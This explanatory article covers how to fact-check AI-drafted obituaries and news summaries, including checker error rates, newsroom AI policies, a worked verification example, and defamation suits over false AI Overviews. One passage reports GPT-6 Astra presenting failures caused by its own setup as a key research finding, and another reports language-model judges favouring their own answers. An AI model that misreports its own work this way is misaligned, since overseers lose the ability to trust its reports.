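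Checking with a different model can help a lot. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answers. In one test, this raised the detection score for repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83. The biggest gains came from a larger model made by a different developer.

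These were questions on trivia and science, for which plenty of correct text exists. Two models from different companies may be much more likely to make the same mistake when the web pages on a subject are wrong. Any checker that searched for Eminem's performance at Jacklyn Bezos's funeral would have found the same fabricated pages.

Researchers can also overestimate a model judge's accuracy if they test it against labels written by a language model. Chen and colleagues found that one judge appeared to be 93% accurate against such labels but was 74% accurate against labels that people had verified.

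Models may also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. It also favoured answers from models in its own family by about the same amount. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for bias toward their own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater ability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

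Some of this apparent self-preference may reflect a lack of ability. A model that can't solve a maths problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by comparing models of similar ability. The adjustment removed almost 99% of the average self-preference on a set of maths problems, but on a broad multiple-choice exam, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

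The distinction helps developers decide what to fix, but it matters less to a family, since the error gets through either way. Self-preference may also be weaker when the judge has a source to compare with. Tamber and colleagues had three models count their own and each other's unfaithful answers, and no model gave itself the lowest count. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 31 of its own and 29 from o3-mini, while the other two judges found the fewest in Gemini's answers.

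### A draft with 40 claims

Suppose an obituary makes 40 claims, 3 of them false, and a checker catches 85% of false claims and wrongly flags 8% of true ones. These invented rates are a little better than FaithJudge's 81% and 13%, which were for whole summaries. On average, the checker would produce:

- correct flags: 3 × 0.85 = 2.55
- false alarms: 37 × 0.08 = 2.96

The daughter would therefore have five or six claims to look into instead of 40, which would save her time when she has a funeral to arrange. But more than half of the flags would be false alarms. A draft with no false claims would still get about three flags, so she couldn't learn much from the number of flags about whether the draft was accurate.

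If the checker's misses are independent, the chance that at least one false claim gets past it is:

1 − 0.85³ = 1 − 0.614 ≈ 39%

So even if she investigated every flag and fixed every real mistake the flags revealed, she would still have about a 40% chance of publishing an error.

A second checker with the same error rates would cut a false claim's chance of getting through from 15% to 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15) if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's.

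| Checking | Chance that a false claim remains | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 39% | 3.0 |
| Two checkers with unrelated mistakes | 7% | 5.7 |
| Two checkers with identical mistakes | 39% | 3.0 |

Real pairs of checkers would usually fall between the last two rows. The three false claims may also not be independent. If they all come from one mix-up with the piano teacher, the checker might catch all of them or none. The chance of publishing any error would then be only 15%, but an obituary with one error would have all three.

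### Facts that are in no record

A perfect checker would remove the 39%, and models may get close to that for short drafts with good sources. But the 85% measures how well the checker compares a claim with a record, and better comparison doesn't help when there is no record.

Suppose a draft obituary reads "Her friends called her Birdie". If the family's notes and the web contain no nickname, the checker can only report that it found no support, whether the nickname is real or the model made it up. *FActScore* scores a text against a particular source, so missing support counts against a claim even if it is true. Some systems separate "contradicted" claims from "not found" ones, but even a more capable model couldn't determine which of the "not found" claims were true.

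A gap in the record can also hide an error completely. Suppose the notes and the draft both list a daughter and two sons. The checker passes the sentence because it matches the notes. But Calloway also had a third son, who stopped speaking to the family in 1994, and whoever wrote the notes left him out. The software could find him in a birth register if it had access and was set up to search it, but the register wouldn't show whether his mother wanted him in her obituary.

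Recent deaths are hard to check because records are not updated immediately. On the morning after Calloway dies, a web search may find only pages that describe her as living, so a cautious checker would flag the statement that she has died, even though everybody in the house knows it is true. It would also pass "her husband, Tom, survives her" if the notes are a year old and Tom has died since.

Sometimes the record exists but needs interpreting. In one of Epoch's tests, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra had set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. Software that compared the report with the results would have found the failures there and might well have passed the claim, because catching the mistake required someone to ask why the runs had failed.

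Developers can shrink these gaps by giving checkers access to more records, such as civil registers, newspaper archives or a family's old letters. A program could also ask the daughter about only the claims it couldn't trace. That seems a better use of her time than proofreading 40 claims, most of which the software can match to the notes. But the obituary would then depend on her answers. She might remember that Tom was a porter and that the nickname was real. Her uncle might be the only one who knows the year their mother changed hospitals, and the family would still have to decide what to do about the third son.

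## How should a draft be checked before it is published?

*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, from CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, found that newsrooms' AI policies share a commitment to having a person check AI-written text before publication, but few give practical steps for doing so. CNTI (2026) also found that policies rarely cover how to choose AI tools made by other companies, even though these tools' algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions.

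An editor or relative who wants a procedure therefore has to put one together. They can take much of it from obituary writers' accounts of their work, since those writers checked what families told them long before chatbots existed.

### What newsrooms require

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has gradually loosened its rules on generative AI. In 2023 it prohibited staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools to create publishable text, and it classed their output as "unvetted source material" (The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*). AP journalists were accountable for accuracy, according to the agency's own announcement, Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*. A year later AP began experimenting with uses such as translation, as long as the process started with a journalist's work and a journalist edited the result (America's Newspapers'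 *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*). Its latest rules allow AI to help with headlines and story summaries, but not to replace fact-checking. A journalist must review every output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

Reuters and the British agency PA Media disagree about whether AI may write text for customers. Tobitt (2026), in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*, describes a Reuters tool called Fact Genie, which turns company press releases into headlines and "urgents", the first one to three paragraphs of a breaking story. A person checks this text before it is published. PA uses AI for transcription and for searching archives, but never to write what it sends to customers. When a conference host asked whether PA would let AI summarise a batch of press releases, its editor-in-chief said no, and the editor-in-chief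 of Reuters said that Reuters does.

The BBC's position in March 2025 was between the two. A BBC interviewee told the EBU (2025) that internal guidance ruled out using generative AI to create news or factual content directly, but that the BBC saw real value in it for summaries and reformatting. *The Guardian* revised its policy a year later and now permits limited uses, such as analysing parliamentary documents, with human oversight and explicit permission, according to an article republished by State of Digital Publishing.

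Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) makes journalists responsible for everything they publish. It still allows a newsroom's chatbot to answer readers without prior review if the newsroom has built in safeguards and monitors the chatbot regularly.

These rules establish who is responsible and what AI may write, but they don't include specific checks, such as calling a funeral home. AP's old phrase, "unvetted source material", comes closest to practical advice, because journalists already know not to print a stranger's tip until a document or another person confirms it.

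The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* is more specific, breaking the criteria from the EBU's audit into detailed checklists. Because the BBC and the EBU designed it for chatbots' answers to news questions, it doesn't set an order for the checks or cover relatives or birth certificates, but most of its tests also suit obituaries.

### Confirm the death

In an invented case, Susan emails a local newspaper in Ohio to report that her mother, Helen Marsh, a retired school librarian, has died. She attaches notes, and an editor plans to have a chatbot turn them into an obituary.

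The editor first confirms the death, because if Marsh is alive, the other checks are pointless. The editor shouldn't use a phone number from Susan's email, since a hoaxer could supply a number and someone to answer it. Looking up the funeral home's number on its own website or in a directory is safer. Another web page reporting the death is not confirmation, since six sites wrongly declared Brian Vastag dead.

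Some publishers have made this step routine. *My funeral home received a request to verify a death* explains that Column, a company that handles paid notices, emails the funeral home or cremation society named for the death. Staff click "Verify Death" before they see a page with the date, and if the date is wrong, they have to email the company separately. They could therefore confirm the death without checking the date, so an editor who phones should ask for the date instead of reading it out for agreement.

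Reporters also call the family, often within hours of the death. Most families don't mind. An obituary writer at the *New York Times* told *The Paris Review* that perhaps three families had ever refused to talk.

A daughter writing about her own mother can skip this step, but she should still ask the funeral home for the details of the service, which may have changed.

### Collect the record before drafting

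*14 Lessons from Writing About the Dead* (Hare, 2021) lists the steps an obituary writer at the *Tampa Bay Times* has learned to take. Background research is fourth, searching the archives is fifth, and fact-checking is tenth, by which time the writer has material to check against. According to Poynter, the four-person obituary desk at the *Washington Post* interviews experts, reads biographies and memoirs, reviews clippings and listens to old interviews as part of its research.

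Sandra Martin, a former obituary writer at the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, consults reference works before she rings the family, because relatives may want to suppress some facts, such as previous wives or scandals, and emphasise others. Public figures may also have a publicist, who can perform what the *Times* writer called "this one last act of publicity". Martin also uses Wikipedia, but checks the sources in its footnotes.

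Honest relatives also make mistakes. Sylvia Stead, the *Globe*'s public editor, counted 325 errors in the paper and online over a year, nine of them in obituaries. Calculating an error rate would require the number of obituaries the paper ran. Stead writes that grieving relatives may not know which university someone attended 50 years ago, or the names of grandchildren's spouses. One was sure that a dead relative had been married to a famous man's daughter, but a reader knew that she was the man's niece.

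For a private person, there may be only a few documents to check a draft against. Parting Stone's *How to Write an Obituary*, a guide on a company's blog, recommends taking the date of birth from a driving licence, a passport or the worksheet for the death certificate. The worksheet is the least reliable of these because a funeral home usually fills it in from what the family says. Nolo's *Obituary Information Fact Sheet* has spaces for survivors, degrees and military service, and its publisher says that filling it in reduces the chance of error.

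The editor asks Susan for photographs of her mother's birth and marriage certificates, the letter she received on retiring, and the programme from her father's funeral. Collecting these first also helps because someone who reads a polished draft and then looks for evidence will tend to look for evidence that it is right.

### Draft only from the record

Susan's invented notes, which the editor has numbered, are:

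1. Helen Marsh, born 14 March 1941 in Dayton.
2. Died Monday 2 March 2026 at St Anne's Hospital.
3. Librarian at Fairview Elementary School, 1966 to 2001.
4. Married Frank in 1964. He died in 2019.
5. Children: me (husband Paul) and David.
6. Brother: Leonard, in Toledo.
7. Funeral Saturday 7 March, 11 am, Grace Church.
8. From me: "Mom never once told a child to be quiet. She just lowered her own voice until they did too."

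The editor pastes the numbered notes into a chatbot and tells it to use only those notes, put the note's number after each sentence, and write ASK wherever a fact is missing. These instructions are more useful than a general request for accuracy, which made most models' summaries worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but the model may not follow them.

The notes should also leave out anything private that the obituary won't use. In its 2023 guidelines, AP urged journalists not to put confidential information into AI tools, and a family's papers may contain medical details or account numbers.

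With the note numbers removed, the chatbot's draft reads:

> Helen Marsh died peacefully at St Anne's Hospital on 2 March 2026, surrounded by family. She was 85. Born in Dayton on 14 March 1941, she was the librarian at Fairview Elementary School from 1966 to 2001, and in 1994 she won the state's School Librarian of the Year award. She married Frank in 1964, and he died in 2019. "Mom never told a child to be quiet. She simply lowered her own voice," said her daughter, Susan. She leaves Susan, her son-in-law, Paul, and her son, David. The funeral is at 11 am on Saturday 7 March at Grace Church.

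The paragraph is decent but has five errors. The chatbot added an award that isn't in the notes because the editor had left its web search on.

The note numbers didn't expose the additions, because a reference attached to a whole sentence can make an unsupported phrase in it look supported. The first sentence cited note 2, and most of it does come from that note. The sentence that mentioned the award also mentioned Fairview Elementary School and cited note 3.

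### Split the draft into claims and trace each one

The editor lists each claim in the draft separately and finds a document or a named person to support it. "The family" is too vague to count as a source, because someone may need to know whom to call if a question comes up later.

| | Claim in the draft | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She died on 2 March 2026. | Funeral director, by phone | Correct |
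| 2 | She died at St Anne's Hospital. | Funeral director, by phone | Correct |
| 3 | She died peacefully, surrounded by family. | None; Susan says nobody arrived in time | Cut |
| 4 | She was 85. | Birth certificate and date of death | Wrong: she was 84 |
| 5 | She was born in Dayton. | Birth certificate | Correct |
| 6 | She was born on 14 March 1941. | Birth certificate | Correct |
| 7 | She was the librarian at Fairview Elementary School. | Retirement letter | Correct |
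| 8 | She worked there from 1966 to 2001. | Retirement letter | Correct |
| 9 | She won a state award in 1994. | News article about another Helen Marsh | Cut |
| 10 | She married Frank in 1964. | Marriage certificate | Correct |
| 11 | Frank died in 2019. | Programme from his funeral | Correct |
| 12 | Susan's remark | Note 8 | Wrong: words changed |
| 13 | She leaves a daughter, Susan, and a son-in-law, Paul. | Susan, then David | Correct |
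| 14 | She leaves a son, David. | Susan, then David | Correct |
| 15 | The funeral is at 11 am on Saturday 7 March at Grace Church. | Funeral director, by phone | Correct |
| – | Nothing about her brother, Leonard | Note 6 | Add |

Claim 3 contains two claims, but asking Susan one question settles both. The hospital had rung her at four in the morning, and her mother died before she or David could get there. Susan would notice the phrase, but an editor could easily overlook it because it is so common in death notices.

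An automatic checker could do much of this comparison and would probably flag claims 3 and 9. It could not ring Susan.

When a claim has a link, the editor opens it and checks who wrote the page. Gemini once supported a sentence about Greenland by citing a shared Gemini chat, according to the toolkit. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article that did not exist. Failing to find a source doesn't prove that a claim is false. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and concluded that "according to" the broadcaster he had not made one. The toolkit classes this as an error of logic. In Marsh's case, the notes mention no award, so the editor asks Susan about it before stating that Marsh never won one.

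### Compare the quotation and redo the sums

The toolkit's standard for a quotation is the exact words, in the same order, from the right person. The draft dropped "once", changed "just" to "simply" and left out "until they did too" at the end. These changes don't alter Susan's meaning much, but the last four words were the point of the story. The quickest method is to copy the original over the draft's version instead of comparing the two. If the words came from a recording, the editor has to listen to it.

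To work out an age, subtract the year of birth from the year of death, and take off one more if the person died before that year's birthday:

2026 − 1941 − 1 = 84

Marsh died 12 days before her 85th birthday, so she was 84. Both dates in the draft were right, and checking them alone would not have caught the mistake in her age. Any number that depends on other numbers needs its own check, including ages, lengths of marriage and counts of grandchildren. Weekdays also need to be checked against their dates. The draft has the right weekday for the funeral, since 7 March 2026 is a Saturday.

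A stated length of service can be misleading or false if it includes a gap. Perplexity generated the claim that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, but he spent four of those years as prime minister. If Marsh had left Fairview for three years when her children were small, "from 1966 to 2001" would hide the gap, and "for 35 years" would be false.

### Check the names with a second relative

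Parting Stone recommends asking a second family member to spell every survivor's name. The editor rings David and asks him to list the survivors and spell their names, because if the editor read the list aloud, David might agree to a version that only sounded right. David immediately mentions his uncle Leonard, and the editor notices that Leonard is missing from the draft.

Relatives can also disagree. Stead writes that siblings may remember quite different things and that their disputes are hard to resolve without a formal record. An obituary rarely has to resolve them. If Susan remembers her parents meeting in 1961 and David is sure it was 1962, the obituary can say "in the early 1960s", which is true either way, or leave the year out.

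Agreement between relatives is weaker evidence when they learned the story from the same person. Susan and David are good sources for how to spell Leonard, but if they say their mother was the first woman to do something, they may both be repeating what she told them. Stead mentions such "firsts" among the facts that the *Globe* has got wrong. An editor should look for outside evidence or attribute the claim to the family.

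### Look for a namesake

The award would have passed an ordinary source check, because a genuine 1994 newspaper article reports that a school librarian called Helen Marsh won it. The name, job and state all match those in the draft.

The matching details are the ones that brought up the article, so they can't help to tell the two women apart. The editor needs a detail that wasn't used in the search, such as a spouse, a date of birth or a particular school. According to the article, the winner was at a school in Cleveland, but the retirement letter shows that Marsh was at Fairview throughout 1994. Susan confirms that her mother never won anything like it and would have mentioned it if she had.

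It also helps to search for the name without the job or town, to see how many people share it. For a common name, it is safest to use information from the web only if a relative or a document connects it to the right person.

### Read once more for omissions and tone

The editor can find omissions such as Leonard by ticking off each line of the notes that appears in the draft. Leonard's line, note 6, has no tick. In this example David had already mentioned him, but not every family will have someone who notices the omission.

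The notes may also have gaps, and how to handle them depends on whether the text is a paid death notice or a news obituary. In KQED's *The Art of Obituaries* (2012), the obituary writer Powell describes a news obituary as "not a eulogy" but a news story, which shouldn't leave readers with questions. Another obituary writer, Bernstein, works for a newspaper that includes all of a person's marriages, which sometimes upsets families. Even that newspaper generally gets permission from the family or partner before mentioning suicide or HIV. For a paid death notice, the editor only has to check that the family, not the chatbot, decided what to leave out.

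Tone needs a separate reading because stock phrases can contain claims. In Vice's *It's Easy to Die but Not Easy to Get Your Obituary*, a *New York Times* obituary writer complained about small-town papers that print a family's announcement as news, full of lines such as "He died doing what he loved." The toolkit warns that chatbots similarly add opinions in their own voice, which readers may attribute to a source. If the draft had called Marsh "a beloved figure at Fairview", the editor could have asked Susan for a story instead. Her remark about lowered voices conveys more than that phrase would.

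The corrected obituary reads:

> Helen Marsh died at St Anne's Hospital on 2 March 2026, aged 84. She was born in Dayton on 14 March 1941 and was the librarian at Fairview Elementary School from 1966 to 2001. She married Frank in 1964, and he died in 2019. "Mom never once told a child to be quiet. She just lowered her own voice until they did too," said her daughter, Susan. She leaves Susan; her son-in-law, Paul; her son, David; and her brother, Leonard, of Toledo. The funeral is at 11 am on Saturday 7 March at Grace Church.

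The editor should make these corrections by hand. A chatbot asked to fix five mistakes may rewrite the whole paragraph, and the editor would then have to check all 15 claims again.

People can also introduce errors into a finished text. In a comment on the blog Genealogy Tip of the Day, a reader describes writing an obituary for a mother-in-law with 16 grandchildren. The funeral home changed the number to 2, and the reader caught the error only because the home sent its version back before passing it to the newspaper. According to the blog, newspapers mostly print death notices as submitted, so the family should ask to see the text after everyone else has finished editing it.

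### Record who approved it

The editor records who approved which version of the text and when, and keeps the table of claims with that record. People seem to check more carefully when they have to answer for their accuracy, as the experiments on automation bias suggested. If a reader later disputes a date, the table shows which document to check.

European publishers also have a legal reason. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations operating there to tell readers when AI generated a text that they publish to keep people informed about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper relying on this exemption would be wise to keep a record of the review. Marsh's obituary might not count as a matter of public interest, even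 in a European newspaper, though a minister's surely would.

A signature is weak evidence that a draft was checked, because the signer may have only skimmed it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees AI policy at Czech Television, doubts how well the exception will work. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. A column of named sources is better evidence, because it is harder to fill in without opening any of them.

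### Checking a summary of the news

A news summary is usually easier to check than an obituary because its source is a published article. The checker still splits the summary into claims, but can trace most of them to a sentence in the article.

The checker of a summary should confirm that the source article is still current, just as the checker of an obituary confirms the death. The checker looks at the article's date first, then searches for later news. Copilot accurately reported a 2023 CBC story when it wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden joined in 2024. In June 2025, it also wrote that two NASA astronauts were expected back on Earth that February, when they had already returned.

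After that, the words most worth checking are often small ones:

- *Who said it.* Copilot gave the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it.
- *What caused what.* Another Copilot answer implied that public anger over the alleged salute led to Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser, without any evidence of a link.
- *Who the speaker is.* Perplexity called someone a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of Vice President JD Vance.

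To find omissions, a checker starts with the article and looks for its facts in the summary, as with Susan's notes. An answer about the salvage of the *Bayesian*, a sunken yacht, left out the death of a diver, which had seriously delayed the work. Galloni, the Reuters editor-in-chief, thinks AI tools are very good at routine work but have "real trouble prioritising". A checker should therefore decide which fact in the article matters most before reading the summary.

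A correct claim may also be unfit to publish. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, though the country's news outlets had generally chosen not to. Checking the draft against sources would not catch this, because the name was correct.

### When time is short

With only ten minutes, the editor has to choose. A rough way to rank the claims is:

priority = chance of error × harm if wrong ÷ minutes needed to check

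The figures below are guesses for Marsh's draft, with harm on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan's quotation | 20% | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Age | 10% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Time and place of the funeral | 3% | 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| State award | 30% | 6 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Year of marriage | 5% | 2 | 5 | 0.02 |

Editors don't need to do this calculation themselves, but they can learn from the order. The funeral details rank above the award, although they are much less likely to be wrong, because people who go to the wrong church can't attend the funeral later. The award has the highest expected harm in the table (30% × 6 = 1.8) and ranks fourth only because it takes so long to trace. Deleting it is more sensible and takes a second. Most obituaries can lose an award, a superlative or a stock phrase without anybody noticing.

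The death itself isn't in the table because it always comes first. If the editor can't confirm it, the obituary waits.

The first claims to check are those that aren't in the notes. Accusations, causes of death and the names of survivors should be checked before dates from the distant past, because errors in them can hurt living people. In a news summary, claims about crime, health or money deserve the same priority. Some omissions, such as leaving out a brother, do as much harm as a false claim, so it is worth using the last two minutes to go through the notes for anything the draft left out.

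### When checking costs more than writing

News organisations publish figures for how fast AI writes, but rarely for how long people take to check its work. Reuters can produce headlines from a press release in seconds and draft an urgent first paragraph in under a minute, according to an agency message published by Talking Biz News. Neither figure includes the time a person spends reviewing the text. Thomson Reuters' *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead* reports that AI bullet points now appear on 94% of major stories, compared with 33% that had such summaries before the tool existed. People therefore have more summaries to check.

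Sannuta Raghu, who runs AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff were going over AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb" and getting tired. Scroll now limits how much of it they have to review, which is sensible because tired reviewers approve more mistakes.

Whether AI saves time on one obituary depends mostly on how long each claim takes to check. Ringing the funeral home and collecting documents take the same time either way, so they can be left out of the comparison. AI then saves time if:

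n × (c − h) < w − s

Here n is the number of claims, c is the minutes needed to check each claim in an AI draft, and h is the minutes needed to check each claim in a draft the person wrote. w is the time needed to write the text by hand, and s is the time spent instructing the chatbot and fixing its draft.

The value of h is usually lower than c because a writer with the birth certificate on the table has already looked at it. People still misremember things and mistype dates, so h is above zero.

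Suppose the editor would need 40 minutes to write Marsh's obituary, or 15 minutes to instruct the chatbot and fix its draft. Either version would contain 15 claims, and each claim in the editor's version would take a minute to check. The chatbot saves time only if each claim in its draft takes less than 2 minutes and 40 seconds to check.

| Minutes to check each AI claim | Total with AI | Total by hand | Result |
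|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 55 minutes | AI saves 25 minutes |
| 2 | 45 minutes | 55 minutes | AI saves 10 minutes |
| 4 | 75 minutes | 55 minutes | AI costs 20 minutes |

These times are also invented, but they show how people can disagree about the tools and both be right. A funeral director with a completed fact sheet can check a claim in seconds, while a reporter writing about a stranger's career may need half an hour for one sentence. Hare "wouldn't let a bot near" reported obituaries, and the calculations support that position.

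The comparison also depends on who is writing. A columnist in Baptist News Global's *How to write an obituary* wondered why anyone would need AI for something that "isn't that hard", but conceded that this was the view of someone who writes for a living. Most people find the task daunting, and funeral directors told the columnist that AI saves them a lot of time. If Susan would spend an evening staring at an empty page, w is large, and even a slow check may be worth it.

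For a plain death notice, though, a chatbot may have little to do. Susan's eight notes already contain every fact in the finished obituary, in a workable order. She could join them into sentences in perhaps 15 minutes, and she would not have to check whether a chatbot had added a stranger's award.

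## What happens after a false summary is published?

Suppose the Ohio editor hadn't noticed that the award belonged to a stranger, and had printed it in Helen Marsh's obituary. Susan calls the next morning, and the newspaper deletes the sentence from its website within minutes. But readers already have the printed edition, a site that copies obituaries still has the sentence, and a search engine may use that copy in its summary. Most people who read about the award will never see the correction, because they have no reason to look up the obituary again.

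### How an error outlives its correction

Doug Plummer, the mayor of a New York village of about 500 people, died of cancer. When a friend looked for his obituary, she found fake ones on sites across the country, some of which attributed his death to an accident, according to KIRO 7's *‘Fake obituaries’ publishing incorrect information about deceased online*. Correcting one of these pages does not correct the others.

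Generated answers are harder to correct than fixed text. An editor can correct a newspaper article once, but the software behind a search summary can write a new version for each search. Dave Barry's corrections, for example, led to a series of different wrong answers.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes James Keene's allegation that Google's AI Overviews made false claims about him for more than a year. Keene is an author whose undercover work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*. By his account, Overviews in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for the murders of three women. He complained that month and again after 27 June, and Google privately apologised for an unknown error. In June 2026, an Overview again said he was serving a life sentence, and another that September called him a "former drug-dealing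 kingpin". Keene has yet to prove these allegations, but if they are true, even someone who gets an apology from Google may not get a lasting correction.

The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that he posted on X in December 2023 about false statements from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and that a Google employee contacted him the same day. About ten weeks later, he says, she wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, all dated after he had sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. Adams (2026), the Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepts these allegations only for the purpose of deciding whether the case could continue.

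### What Google changed about scraped obituaries

In March 2024, after press reports about obituary spam, Google tightened its rules against pages made in bulk mainly to rank well in search. The rules apply whether people or software write the pages. Google also banned buying an abandoned web address to exploit its old reputation. It predicted its efforts would cut "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40%, and the next month it reported a 45% reduction.

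That is Google's figure for all subjects, and it has published no equivalent for obituaries. When CNET searched for obituaries after the rules changed, scraped pages still came up first. The rules may have shortened how long these pages last without keeping them out of the first day's results. A site that Google removes can also return under another address.

Families can reduce the problem by publishing a two-line death notice on the funeral home's site as soon as possible, even if the full obituary takes another week. This gives search engines an accurate page to show. Readers can go straight to the funeral home's site, as Amy Nofziger of AARP, an American organisation for older people, advised in the KIRO 7 report.

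### The Ashley MacIsaac case

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. The community confronted him with a Google AI Overview and cancelled the concert. In his legal claim, MacIsaac attributes the cancellation to complaints from community members, according to the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026).

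According to the summary, MacIsaac was on the national sex offender registry and had convictions for sexual assault, for luring a child online, and for an assault that injured someone. He has no such record. In Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, he attributes the details to articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that the man was from Newfoundland. So the convictions may well have been real, as the death was in Barry's case, but they belonged to somebody else.

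The First Nation publicly apologised, writing that it deeply regretted the harm to MacIsaac's "reputation and livelihood". He wanted to reschedule but didn't feel comfortable going there yet, because people had shared the false story so widely that he doubted a correction could spread as far within a week. He also wondered whether he had lost an earlier concert in Mexico because of the story, though he had no proof. In a later interview with The Canadian Press, carried by CKOM, he described fearing for his safety when he next went on stage.

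Google's Canadian spokesperson replied in December that AI Overviews change often and that the company uses cases where they misread web pages to improve its systems. By May 2026, the false summary no longer appeared, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

In February 2026, MacIsaac sued Google for 1.5 million Canadian dollars in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. He alleged that Google knew, or should have known, that the feature could produce false statements, and that its design was defective. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he also sought to hold the company liable for "foreseeable republication", meaning that Google should have expected people to pass the summary on. He argued that a company shouldn't be less responsible for its software than for a human spokesperson. He also alleged that Google had never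 contacted him, apologised, or admitted that the statements were untrue.

No court will rule on those arguments in this case, because MacIsaac filed a notice ending the lawsuit on 29 July 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026). He gave no reason in the notice, and neither he nor Google answered questions about it. He had said in December that he couldn't afford a case that might last years, but he could also have settled or changed his mind. The cancelled concert and the apology are public facts, but Google's liability remains an allegation.

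### Who is responsible for what the software writes?

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements made to others that damage their reputation. Data-protection law covers how organisations handle personal information, including whether it is accurate. The table compares MacIsaac's claim with those of an American radio host, a solar company and a Norwegian father.

| Case | Legal question | Outcome so far | Weight given to disclaimers | Did anyone believe the text? |
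|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacIsaac v. Google (Ontario) | Is Google liable for a false summary of a person's life? | MacIsaac ended the case in July 2026 | No ruling | Yes, the concert's organisers |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | Did ChatGPT defame Walters to one journalist? | OpenAI won in May 2025 | A lot, in OpenAI's favour | No |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | Is Google liable for contracts lost over a false summary? | Returned to state court in January 2026, with no ruling on liability | No ruling | Yes, according to the company |
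| Holmen's complaint (Norway) | Did OpenAI break its duty to keep personal data accurate? | Apparently undecided | No ruling | The complaint doesn't depend on it |

In the Georgia case, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl suspected a mistake and confirmed it within 90 minutes.

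The court gave three separate reasons for ruling against Walters, which Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes at length:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. He had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's information.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took.
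- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no evidence in reply.

The result is easy to defend on these facts, but the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts can keep assuming that readers distrust AI as they come to rely on it more. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, which he could at least in principle compare with the summary, and he had professional reasons to be careful. The First Nation had a concert coming up when it saw a summary at the top of a Google search.

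Other courts have been less willing to let a disclaimer decide the case. In Starbuck's case, Google relied on its warnings and on Walters. Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, because nothing yet showed which users had seen which warning, and because Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. In Keene's case, the judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. Both rulings only allow the cases to continue.

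Some of Starbuck's evidence also looks weak. He alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he says came from the AI's own output. Google objected that he could hardly call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its figures. The judge thought it possible, at this stage, that the figure was right. But a language model doesn't ordinarily have a record of who has read its answers, so Starbuck will need better evidence for the figure.

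In a ruling reported in June 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams, apparently by confusing them with other businesses. German law had treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they find. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because the linked pages didn't contain the accusations. Google argued that users know AI can be unreliable and can check the links, but the court said this didn't excuse a confident, self-contained accusation. Google plans to appeal.

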